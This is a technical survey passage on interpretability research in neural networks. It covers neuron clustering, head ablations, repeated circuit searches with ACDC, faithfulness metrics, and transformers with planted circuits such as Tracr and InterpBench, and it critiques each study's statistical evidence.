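In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the neurons of each image classifier in two ways: by the absolute weights between neurons, and by the squared rank correlations of their activity. They ran each kind of clustering on the whole network at once and again layer by layer. They tested both kinds of cluster the same way, by removing the part of a cluster that lay in one layer and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing 19 random groups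 of the same size from that layer.

They summarise the results with two numbers. The Fisher statistic is the average of $-\ln p$ over all groups, where $p$ is a group's rank among its matching random groups, expressed as a fraction. A group that does more damage than all 19 random groups has $p = 0.025$ and contributes 3.69, while one in the middle contributes 0.69. The average expected by chance is 0.98. The effect measure is the average of $2x/(x + \mu)$, where $x$ is the damage from the group and $\mu$ is the average damage from the random groups, so 1 means no difference. Each cell below gives the Fisher statistic, then the effect measure.

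| Network and images | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13, 1.12 | 2.05, 1.06 | 1.46, 0.88 | 1.69, 0.93 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29, 0.84 | 1.10, 0.81 | 1.73, 1.08 | 1.46, 0.94 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50, 0.68 | 1.15, 0.81 | 1.40, 0.93 | 1.56, 0.96 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54, 1.21 | 2.15, 1.17 | 1.89, 1.13 | 1.66, 1.06 |
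| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42, 0.93 | 1.29, 0.97 | 1.30, 0.98 | 1.31, 0.98 |

Every Fisher statistic is above chance, but most of the effect measures are below 1. So both kinds of clustering found some unusually important groups, while a typical group was often no more important than random neurons. Hod and colleagues had expected clustering by weights to do worse because it uses no information from running the network, but they found no clear difference.

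They also tested whether the neurons in a group share a function. One test measured how unevenly the damage fell across image classes, and the other measured how strongly a single artificial image could excite the whole group. The cells give the Fisher statistics for class damage first, then for excitation.

| Network and images | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, by layer |
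|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.91, 1.32 | 0.91, 1.21 | 1.00, 1.34 | 1.03, 1.36 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 0.84, 1.10 | 0.94, 1.02 | 0.70, 1.09 | 0.92, 1.05 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.12, 1.46 | 1.27, 1.00 | 0.97, 2.34 | 1.03, 2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.49, 1.72 | 0.56, 1.90 | 0.63, 1.82 | 0.70, 1.85 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | –, 1.91 | –, 2.23 | –, 1.87 | –, 2.01 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.13, – | 0.99, – | 0.92, – | 0.96, – |

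The groups share visual features more than they share classes. The VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 has the largest gap in excitation, in favour of correlations. This is unsurprising because one image can more easily excite neurons that tend to be active together. Similar scores don't mean that the two clusterings group the same neurons together, because Hod and colleagues compared each clustering with random groups, not with the other clustering.

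### Do correlations recover the IOI classes?

The seven classes of heads in the IOI circuit come from patching experiments, so they provide a causal standard for checking a functional map. Li and colleagues compared the functional communities they found in GPT-2 small with the classes of the circuit's 26 heads. Purity is the share of those heads that fall in the community where their class is most common. Normalised mutual information (NMI) runs from 0 to 1 and is also higher when different classes fall in different communities.

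| Grouping | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| By activity | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| By activity, corrected for the length of the stream | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Same procedure on a model with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| By activity, with class labels shuffled | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Layers divided into equal thirds | 0.57 | 0.88 |

Random weights are an easy baseline to beat on NMI. Shuffling the class labels among the 26 heads is a stricter test, because it keeps the communities fixed and measures how much agreement arises by chance. The communities found from activity still agree more with the actual labels than with shuffled ones, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.006. The gain in purity is equivalent to four or five of the 26 heads.

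The last row of the table comes from the published list of heads and uses no activity data. Dividing the model into layers 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11 matches the IOI classes better than the functional map does, because the classes occupy different depths. The communities might therefore match the classes only because both follow depth, and shuffling labels regardless of layer can't rule this out. The functional map may contain more than depth, but showing this would require a null that shuffles labels among heads at similar depths.

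### Ablating heads that are active together

Xu directly tested the causal role of functional groups in two dense models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, and in the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. In each model, Xu zeroed one group of co-active heads and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of heads of the same size. For OLMoE, Xu had sorted passages into sets by the experts they used. Grouping had worked in only one of these sets, and the tested group came from that set.

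| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for controls | Change in right token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, artificial | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, artificial | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 in layers 0–1 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 in layers 0–3 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, passages used to find the group | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
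| OLMoE, other passages | the same 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

Xu counts the four tests on dense models as passes, one of them weak, and the test on OLMoE as a failure. Removing OLMoE's group improved the loss, more so on passages where the group had not appeared. Xu suggests that these heads mostly add noise. Although the group matched the heads' labels well above chance, it was not a circuit that the model needed for its predictions. Xu concludes that clustering by activity can be used to propose a circuit but not to confirm one.

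Xu recommends the right token's logit as the main measure of damage, but the loss depends on all the logits:

$$\text{loss} = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_{\text{right}}$$

If every logit falls by 3, the predictions don't change. In Pythia on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term of the loss must have fallen by 2.95 on average. Xu attributes the small rise in loss to later layers making up for the missing heads, but a nearly uniform fall in the logits would produce the same result. Accuracy did fall from 27.9% to 21.1%, so there was some real damage. In OLMoE, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52 on the passages used to find the group. Xu describes this as the wrong direction for a circuit, but a fall counts as damage under the criteria set out for the tests, so the verdict of failure rests on the loss.

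The passes are weak evidence about which heads perform induction, because OLMo hardly performed induction on the artificial text even before any ablation. It answered only 1% of the 2,000 prompts correctly, and its loss of 9.47 was not far below the 10.8 expected from guessing uniformly. The ablation reduced accuracy fourfold, to 0.25%, but that is a drop from 20 correct answers to 5.

Xu also uses only five random sets as controls. A group no different from the controls would do more damage than all five one time in six. Xu reports z-scores, but five values give a poor estimate of the spread. Pythia's result on artificial text is 2.05 standard deviations above the controls, and even if the controls are normally distributed, chance alone would produce a result that high about 7% of the time. OLMo's result on natural text, 36 standard deviations above, depends on five controls that happened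 to lie very close together. Huang, by comparison, drew 1,000 random sets of heads and another 1,000 matched by layer, and tested the chosen heads on examples not used to choose them.

Another problem is that Xu drew the controls from the same layers as the group only for the artificial text. For the natural text, the controls could come from any layer, while the groups from the dense models lay in the first two to four. Removing early heads often does general damage, so the largest effects in the table may be due as much to the groups' position as to their shared activity.

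Xu didn't pick out the groups from activity alone, but also used labels for what each head attends to, both to choose the number of clusters and to choose which cluster to ablate. The groups also changed with the text. Within one model, the adjusted Rand index between groups from artificial and natural text was between 0.00 and 0.15, which is little or no agreement. Neither map is wrong, since each describes activity on its own text, but passing the test once doesn't show that a group is a fixed part of the model.

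### Selective activity and causal effect

Mismatches also appear for single components. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tabular data. Two heads in its first layer concentrate their attention equally, but only one has a large effect when ablated. These results are consistent because the attention pattern shows how selectively a head reads, while ablation shows whether the output depends on what it read.

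In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of mismatch inside heads that copy a web domain or IP address from the prompt. They ranked the coordinates of each head's output by how much zeroing each one lowered the probability of the right answer, and again by how well its value distinguished these prompts from ordinary ones. The two rankings shared a top coordinate in only one of five models. A coordinate can therefore indicate the kind of prompt without helping the model answer it.

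*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) identified learned features in layer 9 of GPT-2 that are most active when a particular name is the right answer to an IOI sentence. Ablating one of these features lowered the right name's lead by 0.67 logits on average when the feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Ablating fifteen together still left 98% of the answers right. The average lead was 3.71 logits, so losing 0.67 would rarely change an answer. These features can therefore contribute to the behaviour without being necessary for it.

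Xu tracked the relationship between attention heads' patterns and their effects through training. The study used heads that, in the finished model, attend to either the first token of the text or the previous token. At earlier checkpoints, Xu measured the ratio of each head's attention on that target to its attention on other positions, and counted a pattern as clear once the ratio reached 30. Xu also ablated the heads at these checkpoints.

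| Model and training so far | Heads' final class | Attention ratio | Loss, z-score | Accuracy, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion tokens | previous-token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia, 2 billion | first-token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| Pythia, 6 billion | first-token | 8.7 | +3.5 | −8.0 |
| OLMo, 2 billion | first-token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 20 billion | first-token | 4.6 | +2.4 | −8.4 |
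| OLMoE, 419 billion | first-token | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 838 billion | first-token | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

A clear attention pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for a head to contribute to the model's performance. Pythia's previous-token heads had a sharp pattern after a billion tokens, but removing them improved the loss. OLMo's first-token heads had no sharp pattern after 2 billion tokens, yet removing them already lowered accuracy. In OLMoE, the ratio grew sixfold between 419 and 838 billion tokens, while the damage from removing the heads stayed about the same.

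The OLMo ablation shows that the model already depended on these heads early in training, which Xu describes as function appearing before form. It doesn't show that the heads were already doing their final job. Xu chose them by what they do at the end of training, and early on they may have been doing something else that the model also needed.

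## Testing circuits by repetition and against known mechanisms

If a circuit is a real property of a model, a second search should return roughly the same edges. A search of a network with a deliberately planted mechanism should also find that mechanism. Researchers have tried both checks, most often with ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output.

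### Copying common and rare words

Makou and colleagues studied circuits for a single task, changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model should then give the target. In the corrupted version, random words replace the repeated five. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training text and added a control set that follows natural frequencies. For each of these five conditions, they drew three fresh samples of prompts and ran ACDC on each sample in five Pythia models, extracting 75 circuits in total.

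The overlap in this table is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number in either.

| Pythia model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
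| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from the same band are more alike than circuits from different bands, and the gap is statistically clear in every model. On its own, that would suggest separate machinery for rare words. But the gap is tiny compared with the variation between samples. In the 1.4B model, two circuits of equal size from the same band would have about 56% of their edges in common, and two from different bands about 54%. (The searches are still far from arbitrary, since random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.014.)

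The circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own. The one sizeable exception is in the 1.4B model, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the study with subject–verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

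Edges found in all five conditions are not enough to match the full circuits' accuracy, and in the 1.4B model they reach only 14% of it. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model with more than 70M parameters. The set common to all five contains many previous-token and induction heads, which are the known mechanism for copying.

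Two further results are weaker than they look. Adding a band's remaining edges to the strict core helped other bands 81–97% as much as it helped that band. But the improvement equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges apparently include many that several bands share, and these would be expected to help everywhere. Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and in models above 70M parameters the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time. That figure comes from the layer where swapping worked best, a late one (layer 21 of 24 in the 1.4B model), where the stream may already contain the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

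Finding no separate mechanisms here could mean that the procedure cannot detect them. To test this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and give the token that followed it. After the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads from the last three layers damaged copying but left recall from the table intact, and removing the MLPs had the opposite effect.

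In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes. On a test with two possible answers, a circuit scored 99.9% on its own rule and 58% on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention and the other on MLPs. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share most of their heads, which would make them harder to tell apart.

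### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

All the accuracies above come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that ACDC selected. Most studies instead use source-level evaluation, which keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the 24-layer Pythia models, an MLP in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges, so selecting one of them also restores the other 391.

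In the 1.4B model, the strict core scored about 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the 70M model, the source-level score was 22 points higher. Source-level scoring would have made the incomplete core look like a finished circuit. It can fairly test claims about which components matter, but not claims about which connections matter.

### Listing every circuit in a tiny network

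The variety might come from how ACDC searches. To avoid relying on a search, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When run on their own, 85 of its circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit.

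They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, for instance as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in all.

Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Such counts exaggerate the problem, because they treat two circuits that differ by one superfluous edge as separate. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms can pass the same intervention test. This may happen less in larger networks if they perform more tasks, since training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

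### Two IOI circuits with little in common

Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2, but a search can be penalized for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for IOI by training a mask over the edges. It found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the correct name first every time. They share 96 edges, while random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 searches with the penalty. Without the penalty, searches that differed only in their random starting points had just 20 edges in common.

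These circuits only had to rank one name above another, which is a lenient standard. Chen and colleagues also ran an existing mask-training method with two losses. The least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.064 when the loss concerned only the right answer, and 0.34 when the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Many circuits can meet a lenient standard because the effects of edges add up. Suppose 20 edges each add 0.2 to the right name's lead, and a circuit passes if the lead reaches 2. Any ten of the edges are enough, so 184,756 circuits of that size pass. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, assuming that effects are roughly linear.

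Their smallest circuit has three edges and gets 86.7% of sentences right. It runs from the embedding to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, so in the full model it makes the right name less likely. With its queries and keys zeroed, the head can only attend evenly to the whole sentence, which probably explains the result. It would then suppress the repeated name twice and the right name only once, leaving the right name ahead. If so, this circuit solves the task in a way that the full model doesn't.

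Groups of neurons show the same additive pattern. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had on a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, "Simba". This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

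Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's original lead was under 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz picked the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. Since the neurons' effects roughly add up, a few neurons can overturn a small lead, which leaves enough others for a second subset to do the same.

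### Scores that move with the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit kept 87% of the right name's lead, but other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score. Ablating at every token position lowered it, as did replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of with an average. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, which used specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

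The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the model's. If the model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.6, dividing the average leads gives 1.8/2.1, or 86%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when averaging the percentages, and some single sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

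They conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition, because mean ablation, unlike zero ablation, already supplies the signal that a name comes next. Yavuz found that on questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons in a small Qwen model cut the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three statistical tests:

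- Equivalence: the circuit outscores the full model on about half the inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge matters more than removing an edge that was added at random.

They applied the tests to four published circuits in trained models and two in transformers compiled from programs by a tool called Tracr.

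| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, two programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year ("1517 to 15…") | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit would fail it if its lead were 3.55 on every sentence and the model's were 3.56. Failing minimality is more informative, because it means some edges are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit and half of the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they do contain real structure. The two circuits that did better come from toy transformers.

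### Unreliable search or redundant network?

Repeated searches may find different circuits because the search is unreliable and keeps edges more or less by accident, or because the network is redundant and contains several pathways that can each perform the task. Chen and colleagues favour redundancy, and argue that the alternative pathways are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which respond to damage. Makou and colleagues are more careful, treating their results as direct evidence that searches vary and that many small subgraphs pass the same test, but only as compatible with separate pathways.

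Repetition alone can't show whether a circuit varies because the search method is unreliable or because the model is redundant. Chen and colleagues reran ACDC on IOI, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. The order doesn't affect the model's computation, which suggests that ACDC is unreliable. But redundancy could also explain the variation, because the search order decides which edge ACDC keeps in a redundant network such as $C = \max(A, B)$.

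Removing circuits from the full model is a better test. If A and B are separate pathways, removing either the edges found only in A or those found only in B should do little harm, but removing both sets should destroy the behaviour. None of the studies above ran exactly this experiment, but some came close. When Makou and colleagues removed a whole circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.4% for the rest. A complete second pathway outside the circuit would have prevented this drop.

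Removing either of Chen and colleagues' two circuits left accuracy at about 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. This is weaker evidence, because their search rewarded circuits whose removal harms performance, and zeroing a thousand edges may harm it for unrelated reasons.

 

The backup name movers in IOI show that redundancy exists on a smaller scale. The evidence best fits a core that the model needs, surrounded by edges that can substitute for one another, with the search choosing among those edges partly by chance.

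Testing the rest of the network can also narrow the choice between circuits. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which several circuits tied on tests of whether each was sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Testing whether the rest of the network could produce or disrupt the behaviour singled out one set of nodes, but different sets of edges between those nodes still tied.

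Some of the variety may come from the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual search returns one circuit per task without checking whether the model handles every example the same way. The results also depend on the size of the nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples of a task but are also similar across unrelated tasks, largely because they contain the same MLP blocks. Circuits of individual neurons differ both between tasks and between examples of the same task.

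### A simulated microprocessor

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty checking their methods, because nobody knows the right answer for a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a classical microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level and on which any experiment is possible. They analyzed the chip's wiring, correlations in its activity and the effects of lesions. According to *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, these techniques did not satisfactorily explain how the processor worked.

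A lesion can show that a task depends on a component without showing what the component computes. Suppose a chip has a circuit for multiplication and runs two games, only one of which multiplies. Destroying a transistor in that circuit stops the game that multiplies and spares the other, so the transistor looks like a part for that game. The game does depend on the transistor, but the lesion doesn't reveal that the transistor is used for multiplication, which has nothing to do with games. An attention head that matters for one task and not for another could be misinterpreted in the same way.

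### Transformers with a planted circuit

Even in a Tracr model, whose mechanism is known for certain, which circuit is right depends on the ablation method. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an edge from the embedding to an attention head carries only the tokens' positions. These are the same in every prompt, so the edge seems unnecessary when its activations are swapped with those from another prompt, but essential when it is set to zero, which destroys the positions.

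Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuits as the edges needed under zero ablation, but their search replaced activations with ones from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, ACDC and two other methods recovered the two test circuits perfectly, so the earlier failures came from how the correct circuits had been defined.

Tracr models are poor stand-ins for trained ones, though, because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of IOI. (This Gupta is not the first author of *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*.) They assign each step of the program to a component of the network. During training, they replace a step's value and the matching component's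 activation with those from another input, and penalise any difference between the program's output and the network's. They also replace the activations of components with no assigned step, and penalise any change in the network's output. Without this second penalty, unassigned components often took part in the computation.

The next table sets the results on 16 of these models beside those on the two Tracr programs.

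| Method | Two Tracr programs, matched ablation | 16 trained models |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | perfect | among the best |
| Subnetwork probing (learned mask) | perfect, on edges | clearly below ACDC, on nodes |
| Head importance (gradients) | perfect, on edges | – |
| EAP | – | poor |
| EAP-IG | – | close to ACDC |

On the 16 models, ACDC outperformed subnetwork probing on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison had left it unclear which method was better. A ranking on planted circuits may not carry over to a language model.

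The trained models are realistic in some respects. Their weight distribution is much closer to that of ordinary transformers than Tracr's is. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected at various thresholds, the trained models' accuracy followed that of ordinarily trained models more closely than the accuracy of Tracr models did. But each network performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The tasks are also relatively simple, as Mueller and colleagues point out.

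The training also penalises any influence from unassigned components, which discourages the backups and alternative routes that make circuits in language models hard to pin down. Failure on these networks therefore reveals a serious problem with a method, but success doesn't show that the method can handle redundancy. With less redundancy, these networks would also be useful for repeating a search many times, because variation between runs would be hard to attribute to the network. The known circuit may still not be the only valid answer, because the networks qualify by matching their program under interventions, and two different algorithms passed that kind of test in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network.

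*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more planted circuits and trains a separate model on them to locate circuits in networks it has not seen. It uses artificial networks because there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. A locator trained this way could learn to rely on features of planted circuits, such as the lack of backup components, that ordinary language models don't share.
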